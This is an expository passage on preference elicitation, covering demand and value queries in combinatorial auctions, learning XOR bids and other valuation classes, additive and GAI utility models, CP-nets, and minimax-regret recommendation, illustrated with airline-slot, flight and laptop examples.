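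Replacing a demand query with value queries can take far more queries. In an example by Blumrosen and Nisan, a bidder values every item at 2, except that one hidden bundle of half the items is worth 2 extra. With twenty items, the auctioneer can find the hidden bundle with one demand query by setting every price at 2.1. Any bundle of ten then costs 21, and only the hidden one is worth more than that, at 22 instead of 20, so the bidder asks for it. A value query about any other bundle of ten reveals only that it is not the hidden one. In the worst case, the auctioneer has to ask about all but one of the 184,756 bundles of ten.

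A demand query leaves this search to the bidder, and the query count does not include the bidder's work. Feige and Jozeph (2014) note in *Demand Queries with Preprocessing* that answering a demand query is NP-hard for submodular valuations, even approximately, so no known method is fast in every case. For gross substitutes valuations, however, a polynomial number of value queries can replace a demand query.

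The choice of query also limits how good an outcome the auctioneer can guarantee. Suppose there are a hundred items and five bidders. Each bidder gets a value of 1 from any bundle that has more than fifty items or contains its favourite set of twenty. The favourite sets do not overlap, so the auctioneer could satisfy all five bidders. But a bundle of fifty items has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a given bidder's favourites. Until a value query names a bundle of fifty or fewer items that contains them, the bidder's answers are the same as those of a bidder who always needs more than fifty items. The auctioneer could satisfy only one bidder of that kind. Under Blumrosen and Nisan's bound, it takes at least 1,048,576 value queries to guarantee more than a fifth of the maximum welfare in this case. Five demand queries, one per bidder, would find all the favourite sets. At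 a price of 0.03 per item, each bidder would choose its favourite twenty for 0.60, because fifty-one items would cost 1.53, more than they are worth.

For general valuations, a polynomial number of demand queries with item prices achieves the best possible approximation ratio, which is of order √m. With only value queries, a polynomial number cannot achieve a ratio better than order m/log m. This difference is relevant to auctions that train a model of each bidder. Soumalias and colleagues observe that the leading designs of this kind used value queries, although real iterative auctions use demand queries.

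*Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* (Nisan and Segal, 2004) describes a class of valuations for which an auctioneer restricted to demand queries needs exponentially more communication than one who can use any protocol, even if the queries can set a separate price for each bundle.

### Learning an XOR bid

Lahaie and Parkes adapted one of Angluin's algorithms to learn XOR bids. Her version learns monotone DNF formulas, which are lists of sets such that the function is 1 if the input contains any set on the list and 0 otherwise. An XOR bid is the same kind of list with a value attached to each set. The auctioneer builds up its copy of the list as follows:

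1. Start with an empty list, which values every bundle at 0.
2. Price every bundle at its value under the current list, and ask the bidder which bundle it wants. If no bundle would leave it a surplus, the list is complete.
3. Otherwise, ask what the named bundle is worth. Take out one item at a time and ask for the value of the rest. If the value stays the same, leave the item out. If the value falls, put the item back.
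4. Add the remaining bundle and its value to the list, and return to step 2.

The table shows the procedure for Airline 3, whose true list is AB at 10 and C at 6.

| Query | Type | Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demand | Everything is free. What do you want? | ABC | The list is incomplete |
| 2 | Value | ABC? | 10 | |
| 3 | Value | BC? | 6 | Keep A |
| 4 | Value | AC? | 6 | Keep B |
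| 5 | Value | AB? | 10 | Drop C and list AB at 10 |
| 6 | Demand | AB and ABC cost 10, and the rest are free. What do you want? | C | The list is incomplete |
| 7 | Value | C? | 6 | List C at 6 |
| 8 | Demand | AB and ABC cost 10, C, AC and BC cost 6, and A and B are free. What do you want? | Nothing | The list is complete |

After query 7 the auctioneer does not need to test removing C, because an empty bundle is worth 0. The total is three demand queries and five value queries. The auctioneer could have asked for the values of all seven bundles instead, so the algorithm saves nothing with three items. With thirty items and a list of two entries, the algorithm needs three demand queries and at most 62 value queries, while the full table has more than a billion entries.

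The algorithm relies on free disposal. The auctioneer tested A while C was still in the bundle, and found that B and C together are worth only 6. B alone cannot be worth more than that, so A is still essential without C. When every item in a bundle is essential to its value, that bundle must be on the true list, because an unlisted bundle is worth no more than some smaller bundle inside it. Every entry the auctioneer adds is therefore correct, and its list never overvalues a bundle, as the demand query in step 2 requires.

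If the true list has t bundles, the auctioneer needs t + 1 demand queries, one for each entry and one to confirm the result. Lahaie and Parkes give a maximum of tm value queries, which is enough for the removal tests. If the bidder doesn't volunteer the value of each bundle it names, the auctioneer may also have to ask for it, as in query 2. This can add one value query per entry, which raises the maximum to t(m + 1).

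This bound is useful only when t is small. Suppose an airline values thirty slots independently, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its slots' values. Every bundle is then worth more than any smaller bundle inside it, so the true list has 1,073,741,823 entries and the algorithm needs a demand query for each. An auctioneer who knew the valuation had this form could learn it with thirty value queries, one per slot.

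The removal test also needs exact answers. If Airline 3 estimated ABC at 10 and AB at 9.9, the auctioneer would keep C and put the wrong bundle on its list.

### Item prices and bundle prices

The prices in query 8 are not linear, since A and B are free separately but cost 10 together. Blum and colleagues proved that the auctioneer needs such prices. In their example, the items form a square grid. One bidder is satisfied by any complete row and the other by any complete column. Every row shares an item with every column, so the auctioneer cannot give one bidder a row and the other a column. Each bidder would also be satisfied by one extra bundle. A coin toss for each item decides which bidder's extra bundle contains it, so the two bundles do not overlap and together include every item. Giving each bidder its extra bundle is the only way to satisfy both.

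With item prices, the row bidder will almost never ask for its extra bundle. That bundle contains about half the items in each row, and its items in any given row have at least an even chance of costing half the row's price or more. If this happens in two rows, the bundle costs at least as much as the cheapest complete row, so the auctioneer can't be sure of seeing it. For a grid of 400 items, each bidder's list has only 21 entries, but the auctioneer needs about 25,000 queries on average, even if it can mix demand and value queries. This number grows exponentially with the grid's side length. If every bundle can have its own price, the XOR algorithm needs at most 22 demand queries for each bidder.

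Bundle prices add to the communication an auction needs, because the auctioneer has to send them to the bidders. Lahaie and Parkes have the auctioneer send the current XOR list, which gives the price of every bundle, and this works while the list is short. Blumrosen and Nisan give an example where the list becomes far too long. A bidder values every item at 3, apart from one bundle that is worth up to 2 extra. Pricing each item slightly above 3 reveals that bundle at once, but writing "3 per item" as an XOR list takes an entry for every bundle. They prove that for these valuations, any auction that writes its prices as XOR lists needs exponentially long messages to find the best division, while an auction that uses item prices needs little communication.

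### Other valuations an auctioneer can learn

An auctioneer can avoid a long XOR list by choosing a notation that suits the bidder. One alternative is a polynomial, which assigns positive or negative numbers to certain sets of items and values a bundle at the sum of the numbers for the sets it contains. A bidder who values thirty slots independently needs only thirty terms. But Airline 2, which will pay 4 for any one slot and nothing more for a second, needs all seven possible terms for three slots, while an XOR bid needs only three entries.

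Lahaie and Parkes report that an existing algorithm learns a polynomial with t terms over m items from at most mt + 2 equivalence queries and (mt + 1)(t² + 3t)/2 membership queries. For the thirty independent slots, these limits are 902 and 445,995. Both formulas are polynomial, but no airline would answer that many questions, so theoretical learnability is a weak guide to what an auctioneer can do.

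Some classes of valuations can be learned with value queries alone. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, consider a bidder who buys tools for a set of tasks. In one of their examples, the tools are medical patents, each medicine requires certain patents, and a collection of patents is worth the total value of the medicines the company can make with it. The auctioneer asks for the value of all the patents together, then removes them one at a time until it has isolated one medicine. It subtracts that medicine's value from all later answers and repeats the search. Once the remaining value of the full collection is zero, it has found every medicine. A single value query on the full collection therefore replaces an equivalence query, and the total number of queries is of order mt for m patents and t medicines.

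They also study valuations in the form of a tree in which each item appears once. A traveller might add up the values of a flight and a hotel only if both are available, then take the best of several destinations. For trees that use only sums and maximums, the auctioneer asks about every item and every pair, which takes 465 questions for thirty items. The answers determine the whole tree, because two items' branches meet at a sum if the pair is worth the sum of its parts and at a maximum if it is worth only as much as the better item. Trees that also include the rule that all parts must be present still take on the order of m² queries for m items.

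This method tolerates some error in the answers when the tree has only sums and maximums. If every answer is within δ of a valuation of this form, Zinkevich and colleagues can learn a tree whose error on a bundle of s items is less than 6δs + δ. For a bundle of ten items, answers that are off by up to $1,000 could lead to an error of nearly $61,000 in the learned value.

Threshold valuations are another case where the notation matters. Suppose there are thirty items, and a bidder gets a value of 1 from any ten of a particular twenty. The valuation's XOR list has 184,756 entries. If the auctioneer already knows the threshold is ten, the WINNOW 2 algorithm needs at most about 10,400 equivalence queries to find the twenty relevant items. Blum and colleagues also report later results showing that polynomially many value queries are enough when items interact only in small groups, or when a bidder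 may belong to either of two learnable classes.

Other valuations with short descriptions are still hard to learn. In an example that Blum and colleagues attribute to Angluin, a buyer of shoes is satisfied by any complete pair, or by one particular set with a single shoe from every pair. With twenty pairs, a list of 21 bundles describes this valuation. The auctioneer already knows that the buyer will say "yes" to any bundle containing a pair, so finding the particular set means guessing its exact combination of left and right shoes. This takes more than 500,000 value queries on average.

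Gross substitutes valuations can be hard to learn, even though efficient prices for them are easy to find. In *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries*, Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío (2022) study a version of this class that allows several units of each good. They represent a bidder's demand as a list of positive and negative bids. Their algorithm learns the list in linear time if all the bids are positive, but the general case takes more than polynomially many queries.

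### Finding the best division without learning the valuations

An auctioneer can sometimes find the best division of the items while knowing very little about the bidders. In an example that Blum and colleagues credit to Nisan, one of two bidders values thirty items independently, and the other has an arbitrary valuation. The auctioneer asks the first bidder for its thirty values, uses them as prices, and asks the second bidder what it would buy. The second bidder's choice maximises its own value minus what the first bidder gives up, so 31 queries are enough to find the best division, while learning the second bidder's valuation could take more than a billion.

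An arbitrary valuation has no short description, so that comparison may seem unfair. Blum and colleagues therefore constructed a class of valuations that are easy to describe but still hard to learn. Suppose there are 32 items, and a bidder values a bundle at 1 if it has at least 15 items and at 0 otherwise, except that one particular bundle of 15 is also worth 0. The number 15 and the exceptional bundle describe the valuation completely. But there are more than 565 million bundles of 15, and a value query about any one that isn't the exception rules out only that bundle.

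With two bidders of this type, who have different thresholds and exceptions, the auctioneer can find the best division with nine value queries. It first finds one bidder's threshold by binary search, which takes up to six queries. It then asks that bidder about two bundles of fifteen. At most one bundle is the exception, so if either of these is worth 0, a third bundle of fifteen must be acceptable. The auctioneer therefore knows two acceptable bundles. It asks the other bidder about the seventeen items left over from one of them. If they are worth 1, both bidders are satisfied. If they are worth 0, the auctioneer switches to the other acceptable bundle, without needing to know why. If the seventeen items were the second bidder's exception, the switch satisfies both bidders. Otherwise, seventeen items are too few for the second bidder, and no division could satisfy both.

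When bundles are small, it is also easier to find the best allocation than to learn the valuations. Suppose that each of two bidders has an XOR list over 32 items, with no more than five items in any entry. Each list could have over 200,000 entries. But if the auctioneer assigns each item to one of the two bidders at random, there is at least a 1-in-1,024 chance that both bidders receive the listed bundles they would get in the best allocation. After 5,000 random divisions, with one value query to each bidder per division, the chance of having missed the best allocation is less than 1 per cent.

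Learning each bidder's valuation exactly gives enough information to find the best division, but computing that division may still be hard. Zinkevich and colleagues show that with two bidders whose valuations are trees of sums, maximums and all-or-nothing conditions, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than half the maximum welfare even when the auctioneer knows both valuations.

Learning a valuation approximately may not be enough. In the grid example, an auctioneer who knows about the rows and columns but not the extra bundles can predict the bidders' values for nearly every bundle, yet still misses the only division that satisfies both bidders. Average accuracy over all bundles is therefore a poor test of a learned model of a bidder if the auctioneer will use the model to choose a division.

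Blum and colleagues also used the dual valuations from the communication lower bound to find conditions under which fast allocation implies fast learning. Suppose a bidder's values are all 0 or 1, and the auctioneer wants to know whether its current list of the bidder's acceptable bundles is complete. It invents a second bidder whose valuation is the dual of that list. This bidder is satisfied exactly when the real bidder receives a bundle worth 0 according to the list. The auctioneer then looks for a division of the items that satisfies both bidders. If one exists, the real bidder's share is an acceptable bundle that the list does not cover. If none exists, the list is complete. So if removing entries from any list in a class always leaves a list in that class, a fast way to allocate items between bidders and duals gives a fast way to learn.

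### An auction that stops at an equilibrium

Lahaie and Parkes designed an auction that runs a separate learning algorithm for each bidder and stops as soon as it has found an efficient division. The algorithms can differ, so the auctioneer might use XOR lists for one bidder and polynomials for another. Each round has four steps:

1. The auctioneer questions each bidder until that bidder's algorithm needs an equivalence query or has learned the whole valuation.
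2. It computes the best division under its current guesses, together with personalised bundle prices that support this division.
3. It offers each bidder its bundle at these prices. The bidder accepts or names a bundle it would prefer.
4. If everyone accepts, the auction ends. Otherwise, the auctioneer asks an unsatisfied bidder for the values of the offered bundle and the preferred one, and its algorithm uses the answers to correct the guess.

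A refusal always provides new information. The auctioneer chose prices at which the offered bundle would be the bidder's favourite if the guess were right, so the guess must be wrong about that bundle, the one the bidder prefers, or both. Unlike the simple test that prices each bundle at its guessed value, this comparison works even when the guess is too high. If everyone accepts, each bidder gets its favourite bundle at the quoted prices, and the division earns the seller the highest possible revenue at those prices. These are the two conditions for supporting prices, so the division is efficient even if the guesses are still wrong about other bundles.

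Suppose Airline 3 competes with Airline 2, which values any set of one or more slots at 4. The auctioneer starts with empty lists and zero prices, and offers neither airline anything. Airline 3 asks for all three slots, and four value queries reduce this request to AB, which it values at 10. Airline 2 asks for C, and one value query shows that it values C at 4. The two listed bundles do not overlap, so the auctioneer can offer AB to Airline 3 and C to Airline 2 with every price still at zero. Both accept, and the auction ends with the maximum welfare of 14. The auction used four demand queries and five value queries. The auctioneer never learned that Airline 2 would have paid for A or B, and its list for Airline 3 has no entry for C.

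The auctioneer could have charged each airline the full value on its list. Those prices would have supported the same division under the current guesses, but both airlines would have refused. Airline 3 would have preferred C, which would still have cost it nothing, and Airline 2 would have preferred A or B. The auction would then have continued until the auctioneer had learned both lists in full. Lahaie and Parkes conjectured that lower supporting prices generally reduce how much bidders reveal, but left the question to later experiments.

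In the worst case, the auction still learns every valuation in full. Its query and communication bounds are polynomial in the number of items and the length of the descriptions of the bidders' true valuations. This is consistent with the general communication bound because those descriptions can be exponentially long. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses this auction as the basis for proxies that question bidders in ordinary language.

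Lahaie and Parkes acknowledge that bidders who can write out their valuations could submit them directly, which would take a single query and have a similar limit on communication. Their auction is meant for bidders who can judge one bundle at a time but would struggle to write their preferences in the auctioneer's notation.

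## How far does structure in preferences shrink the problem?

An auctioneer who knows that an airline values thirty slots independently needs only thirty numbers from it. In most practical elicitation methods, the designer similarly assumes that preferences have a certain structure and collects only the numbers that the structure does not determine.

### Additive utility

Braziunas and Boutilier's 2008 survey uses the example of a traveller choosing a flight. With 3 classes, 3 possible numbers of connections, 5 durations and 5 delays, there are 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 outcomes. An additive model treats the utility of a flight as a sum of contributions, one from each attribute:

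u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the value of attribute i, such as "business" for class, and uᵢ gives that value's contribution to utility. The model needs 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 16 local values instead of 225 utilities. A fifth attribute with five values would raise these figures to 21 and 1,125.

Additive independence justifies the sum. It requires the traveller to be indifferent between any two lotteries in which each value of each attribute has the same probability in one as in the other. For example, one coin toss decides between a short flight in economy and a long flight in first class, and another decides between a short flight in first class and a long flight in economy. Both tosses give even chances of short or long and of economy or first, so a traveller with additive utility is indifferent between them. A traveller who cares more about comfort on a long flight than on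 a short one would choose the first toss, so an additive model does not fit that traveller's preferences.

Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, sketches why the condition leads to a sum. Pick a reference flight with duration d₀ and class c₀. A coin toss between (d, c) and (d₀, c₀) gives each attribute the same chances as a coin toss between (d, c₀) and (d₀, c). If the traveller is indifferent between the two, then

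u(d, c) = u(d, c₀) + u(d₀, c) − u(d₀, c₀).

The first term on the right depends only on duration, the second only on class, and the third is a constant.

Ranking the classes in the same order on every flight is a weaker condition, called preferential independence, and it is not enough. The traveller who cares more about comfort on long flights may meet it, since first class can be better than economy on every flight and still be worth more on long flights than on short ones.

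Additive models are popular because most of the questions they require are local, each concerning one attribute while everything else stays equal. One such question is, "Would you rather have an eight-hour flight for certain, or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of four hours and a 30 per cent chance of twelve?" If four and twelve hours are the best and worst durations, a traveller who is indifferent values eight hours at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

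Local answers do not show how much duration matters compared with class. To put the attributes on one scale, the software needs global queries, which are questions about whole flights. It can start from the worst possible flight, raise one attribute at a time to its best value, and ask how good the result is. In this example, it asks about four flights.

### Attributes that interact

Generalized additive independence (GAI) allows attributes to interact within small groups, called factors:

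u(x) = u₁(x in factor 1) + … + uₘ(x in factor m)

Each term depends only on the attributes in its own factor, and the factors may overlap. Peter Fishburn described the model in 1967, and *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) gave it its present name. The 2008 survey uses three factors for the flight example: delay alone, duration with class, and class with connections. They need 5 + 15 + 9 = 29 local values.

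The independence condition now applies to factors, so the traveller must be indifferent between two lotteries if each combination of values within a factor has the same probability in both. The two coin tosses above no longer have to be equally good, because they combine duration and class differently. But the model still rules out some reasonable preferences. For example, a traveller might mind delays more on a flight with connections, because of the risk of missing one. The model can't represent this preference because delay and connections share no factor.

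A designer can add factors until the model fits, but the number of values grows quickly with the size of the largest factor. Putting all four attributes in one factor brings back the table of 225. To keep the model usable, *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) limits factors to single attributes and pairs. With 26 attributes of five values each, there are more than a quintillion outcomes but only 325 pairs, which need at most 8,125 values. In an auction, each item can be treated as a yes-or-no attribute, and a GAI model then amounts to the polynomial notation described in the previous section.

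### Why the terms have no fixed meaning

When factors overlap, value can move from one term to another without changing any total. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) gives an algebraic example, which the table below adapts to a long, direct flight. The table omits delay because it is the same throughout.

| Version of the model | Class | Duration and class term | Class and connections term | Total |
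|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | Economy | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | Business | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | Economy | 10 | −1 | 9 |

Version 2 moves 5 points of business-class value to the right-hand term and 5 points of economy value to the left-hand term. The totals are the same, so the traveller would make the same choices under both versions. But the duration and class term favours business in version 1 and economy in version 2, so a question about that term alone has no right answer. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax Regret Based Elicitation of Generalized Additive Utilities*, warn that purely local questions, with nothing to calibrate one factor against another, risk "severe misrepresentation of user preferences".

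Their solution is to hold a few other attributes at reference values. These attributes are the factor's conditioning set, which contains every outside attribute that shares a factor with one inside. For duration and class, the conditioning set contains only connections. Taking one connection as the reference value, the software can ask:

"Suppose every flight has one connection and the same delay. Would you rather have an eight-hour flight in business class, or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of a four-hour flight in first class and a 30 per cent chance of a twelve-hour flight in economy?"

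The answer has a clear meaning because the traveller compares totals, which do not depend on how the model divides value between terms. The software has to specify the number of connections, since a different number could change the answer, but it can leave out the delay, which adds the same amount to every option and cancels out. Braziunas and Boutilier prove that it can likewise leave out every attribute outside the factor and its conditioning set.

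The software can then combine the answers without counting anything twice. Leaving out delay, and writing k for connections, Fishburn's formula for the flight example is

u(d, c, k) = u(d, c, k₀) + u(d₀, c, k) − u(d₀, c, k₀).

Both of the first two terms include the value of class c, so the formula subtracts it once.

The software still needs some global queries. For each factor, it must find the utility of two whole flights, one with that factor at its best and one with it at its worst, with everything else at reference values. That makes six flights for the three factors, though some may be repeats.

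Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on the car rental problem from the first section. Their GAI model covers its 61 billion configurations with 13 factors and 378 parameters. In a fuller version of their 2007 paper, fewer than 40 local questions alone reduced a recommendation's greatest possible loss from 0.30 to 0.05. Only the strategies that included global questions reduced it to zero. A later section explains how software can recommend a car when the utilities are known only roughly.

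In the paper's other test, which used a database of 186 apartments, the GAI model has 156 parameters, so structure hardly reduced the number of values. But the structure made the questions easier, because a user could compare a few features at a time instead of whole apartments. Braziunas and Boutilier cite earlier research suggesting that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six attributes. By that standard, some of the car rental questions may still be too hard, since a factor can have up to five attributes before the software adds the conditioning set.

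### Bidding languages

Bidders can use this structure by choosing a suitable bidding language. In an OR bid, the bidder lists bundles with prices and offers to buy any number of them that do not overlap, for the sum of their prices. The airline with thirty independent slots needs only thirty entries in an OR bid, whereas its XOR bid would need one for every bundle.

OR bids cannot express every valuation. If Airline 2, which needs only one slot, offered 4 for each of the three slots in an OR bid, it could win all three and pay 12. The auctioneer can prevent this by adding the same imaginary item to each entry. Because there is only one imaginary item to allocate, only one entry can win, and the OR bid works like an XOR bid.

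In *Solving Concisely Expressed Combinatorial Auction Problems*, Boutilier uses a more flexible language that he developed with Holger Hoos. Bidders join items into a formula with AND, OR and XOR, and can attach a price to any part of it. The bid's value is the sum of the prices of the parts that the bidder's items satisfy, except that only the most valuable part of an XOR counts.

One of his examples is a company that wants a machine M and four raw materials. The materials are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but only if the company also gets the machine. It can write:

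(M AND r₁, for 1) OR (M AND r₂, for 2) OR (M AND r₃, for 3) OR (M AND r₄, for 4)

An ordinary list needs 15 bundles, one for each combination of materials with the machine. The auctioneer cannot accept both {M, r₁} and {M, r₂} and add their prices, because both bundles contain the machine. With thirty materials, the logical bid has thirty parts and the list has over a billion bundles.

The language also has an operator for getting any k items from a list. With it, the bidder in the previous section who wants any ten of twenty particular items can write one line instead of a long XOR list.

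Short bids can also make it faster to choose the winners. Boutilier wrote the logical formulas directly into the optimisation problem instead of converting them to lists of bundles. In tests with 30 bids and 30, 60 or 100 items, solution times averaged 0.15 to 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.99 to 1.47 seconds for the converted bids.

The communication bounds imply that no language can describe every valuation concisely. Bidders can also make mistakes when they write their bids. Students have made errors even with the simple reporting language of Course Match, a system for allocating university courses.

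### Rankings without numbers

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes conditional preference networks, which represent rankings for users who cannot easily put numbers on their preferences. For each attribute, the user names the other attributes, called its parents, that affect which of its values they prefer. The user then ranks the attribute's values for every combination of the parents' values.

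In one of their examples, a diner's preferences are as follows:

- **Main course:** meat is better than fish.
- **Soup:** fish soup is better if the main course is meat, and vegetable soup is better if it is fish.
- **Wine:** white is better with fish soup, and red is better with vegetable soup.

Each statement applies when everything else is equal. The network requires conditional preferential independence, which means that once the values of an attribute's parents are fixed, the ranking of that attribute's own values does not depend on any other attribute. Here, the diner's ranking of wines depends on the soup, but once the soup is fixed, it does not depend on the main course.

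The best dinner is easy to find. The software starts with attributes that have no parents and gives each attribute its best value in turn, which leads to meat, fish soup and white wine. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the same procedure gives fish, vegetable soup and red wine.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a practical use in software that displays medical records. The record in their example has six components, such as scans and notes, which the software can show in 432 combinations, but a doctor can describe the preferred display with 13 conditional rankings. When a viewer enlarges one scan, the software rearranges the rest accordingly.

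Comparing two given dinners can be harder. The software has to find a chain of improvements from one to the other, changing one attribute at a time. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), this problem is NP-hard even for networks without cycles. Sometimes no chain exists in either direction. The diner's five rankings put the eight dinners in order except for one pair:

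- meat, vegetable soup and white wine
- fish, vegetable soup and red wine

The first dinner has the better main course, but the wrong soup for it and the wrong wine for the soup. The second dinner's only fault is the worse main course. The network does not determine whether two small faults are worse than one larger one.

Larger networks can leave much more undecided. With ten yes-or-no attributes, none of which affects the ranking of another, the network can compare two outcomes only if one is at least as good on every attribute. That leaves about 89 per cent of pairs undecided. Adding parents would not show how to trade one attribute against another. The software needs utilities or direct comparisons for that. Groups can still vote with CP-nets, as a later section explains.

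### The price of finding the structure

So far, the designer or the user has supplied the structure. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study how to find it by asking about swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute. Suppose the software wants to know what affects the diner's choice of wine, and knows that it depends on at most one other attribute. It asks three questions:

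1. "With meat and fish soup, would you prefer white or red?" The diner says white.
2. "With fish and vegetable soup?" The diner says red, so the choice depends on either the main course or the soup.
3. "With meat and vegetable soup?" The diner says red. Only the soup has changed since the first question, so the soup is the parent.

With more attributes, each further question halves the number of possible parents. For n yes-or-no attributes with at most one parent each, the method takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, where e is the number of links in the network. Sixteen such attributes have 65,536 possible outcomes, but the method takes at most 92 questions.

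Most of the reduction in questions comes from knowing in advance that each attribute has at most one parent. Without a known limit on parents, even very simple preferences can take many questions to learn. Suppose someone's sixteen preferences do not depend on one another at all. Learning them takes 16 questions if this independence is known in advance, and 32 if it is known only that each attribute has at most one parent. If no limit on the number of parents is known, the results of Alanazi and colleagues imply that the software must ask all 524,288 possible swap questions, because any combination it has not asked about could be an exception.

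A designer can also look for structure in other people's answers. *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) proposes using statistical methods to find a decomposition that fits databases of utilities medical researchers have already collected. New patients then face fewer questions if their preferences have a similar structure.

### When the structure is wrong

A model with the wrong structure can produce confident predictions that are badly wrong, even if every reply it relies on is correct. In the three-slot auction, Airline 1 values slots A, B and C at 2, 3 and 3 separately. Suppose the auctioneer assumes that these values add up, and knows that Airline 2 will pay 4 for any one slot. The auctioneer gives A to Airline 2 and B and C to Airline 1, and expects a welfare of 10. But B and C together are worth only 4 to Airline 1, so the true welfare is 8. The auctioneer could not have detected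 this error from the answers about single slots. The best division gives A and B to Airline 1, which values them at 10 together, and C to Airline 2, for a welfare of 14.

CP-nets can go wrong in the same way. If a diner says fish soup is better than vegetable soup, the software infers that fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red wine. A diner who cares more about matching the wine to the soup would disagree, but may not have thought of that case when saying so.

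*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) proposes a partial safeguard. The software starts with simple models and adds interactions only when the answers require them. It makes a prediction only if all the simplest models that fit the answers agree. This avoids some unjustified predictions, but it would not have helped with Airline 1. If the airline had said only that it prefers B to A and C to A, the simplest models would all rank B and C together above A and B together, although the airline actually prefers A and B. The software can't discover this interaction unless someone asks the airline about a pair.

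A factored model can still be useful if its structure is only approximately right, and Braziunas and Boutilier describe these models as "sometimes approximate". If a model's utilities are never more than δ from the true ones, the option it ranks highest is at most 2δ worse than the best, since the model can overrate the first by at most δ and underrate the second by at most δ. With n bidders, the loss in welfare is at most 2nδ. This guarantee is useful only if the error is small for every outcome that might be chosen. Airline 1's additive model is off by 5 for the bundle of A and B, which matters most.

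The car rental experiment does not show how large such errors are in practice, because Braziunas and Boutilier simulated the users by drawing utilities at random from the same GAI model that the software used. The structure the software assumed was therefore always correct.

Some evidence from real people suggests that a decision may not require precise utilities. In a 1998 study of decisions about prenatal testing, described in Boutilier's slides, Chajewska and colleagues used 55 people's utilities for 22 possible outcomes. Only four of the 18 testing strategies they considered were best for any of these people, so a rough model of someone's utilities might often be enough to choose the right strategy. But with only 22 outcomes, analysts could ask about each one directly, so the study does not test whether a factored model would be accurate enough when there are billions of outcomes.

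## How can a system decide when the answers only narrow down the utilities?

Suppose a shopping assistant has to recommend one of two laptops that cost the same. It knows from earlier answers that laptop A is worth between $800 and $1,000 to the shopper, and laptop B between $980 and $1,200. The shopper might still prefer A. But if the assistant recommends B, the shopper can lose at most $20, which happens if A is worth $1,000 and B $980. If it recommends A, the loss could be $400. B is the safer choice, and no further questions about these laptops can save the shopper more than $20. If the shopper values the time and effort of answering the next question at more than that, the assistant should stop asking.

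*Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) turned this reasoning into a method for choosing among billions of options.

### Two kinds of constraint

Hard constraints describe which options exist. In the car rental problem from earlier sections, no luxury sedan has a four-cylinder engine. If L is 1 for a luxury sedan and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 for a four-cylinder engine and 0 otherwise, the constraint is L + F ≤ 1. The rental company already knows these facts, so the software does not need to ask the customer about them.

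The customer's answers constrain the utilities. The answer to a bound query raises the lower limit or reduces the upper limit of one utility parameter. The answer to a comparison query means that one option's total utility is at least as high as another's. In a generalized additive (GAI) model, where an option's utility is a sum of terms for small groups of attributes, both kinds of answer are linear inequalities in the unknown parameters.

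The software keeps the set U of all utility functions that satisfy every inequality so far. If it asks only bound queries, U is a box, with a separate range for each parameter. Comparisons link the parameters. For example, if the shopper says A is better than B, both laptops must be worth between $980 and $1,000, and A must be worth at least as much as B.

### Three levels of regret

Boutilier and colleagues define regret in three steps. The pairwise regret of recommending x instead of x′ is the most the user could lose by it:

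R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise regret against the worst alternative:

MR(x, U) = max over feasible x′ of R(x, x′, U)

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any feasible option achieves:

MMR(U) = min over feasible x of MR(x, U)

The software recommends the option that achieves this minimum. The table adds a third laptop, C, which is worth between $990 and $995.

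| Recommendation | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ($800 to $1,000) | 0 | 400 | 195 | 400 |
| B ($980 to $1,200) | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| C ($990 to $995) | 10 | 210 | 0 | 210 |

B is still the best recommendation. A rule that maximised worst-case utility would choose C, because C is worth at least $990 and B might be worth only $980. But choosing C risks a loss of $210 to avoid a loss of at most $15.

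An extra answer can only remove utility functions from U, so it never increases minimax regret. The software can keep asking until minimax regret falls below a target or is too small to justify another question.

### Finding the option with the least regret

The software can fill in the whole table for three laptops. The car rental problem has far too many configurations for that, so Boutilier and colleagues use integer programming, which optimises a linear formula when some variables must be whole numbers.

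If the utilities were known, the programme would need a variable for each attribute and a yes-or-no variable for each combination of values within a factor. It would maximise the total utility of the chosen combinations, subject to the hard constraints. Because of the GAI structure, the number of yes-or-no variables equals the number of utility parameters, which is 435 in the first test, instead of the number of cars.

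The same structure simplifies regret. When U is a box, the regret of x against x′ is a sum with one term per factor. If the two options differ on a factor, its term is the upper limit for x′ minus the lower limit for x. If they agree, the term is zero. For example, suppose two rental cars have the same size and luggage space, which together are worth $200 to $300 to the customer. Car 1's engine adds $50 to $90, and car 2's adds $70 to $120. Recommending car 2 risks a loss of at most $90 − $70 = $20, because size and luggage space are worth the same in both cars. Comparing the totals, $250 to $390 for car 1 and $270 to $420 for car 2, would overstate this loss as $390 − $270 = $120.

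To find the minimax-regret option, the programme minimises a number M that must be at least as large as the regret of x against every feasible alternative. That means one constraint for every car. Boutilier and colleagues avoid writing them all down by adding constraints only when they matter:

1. Start with a list that contains one arbitrary competitor.
2. Solve the master problem, which finds the option with the smallest maximum regret against the competitors on the list.
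3. Solve the problem of an imaginary adversary, who looks through all feasible options for the competitor that would make this recommendation most regrettable.
4. If the adversary's figure is higher than the master problem's, add the new competitor to the list and return to step 2. If the two figures are equal, stop.

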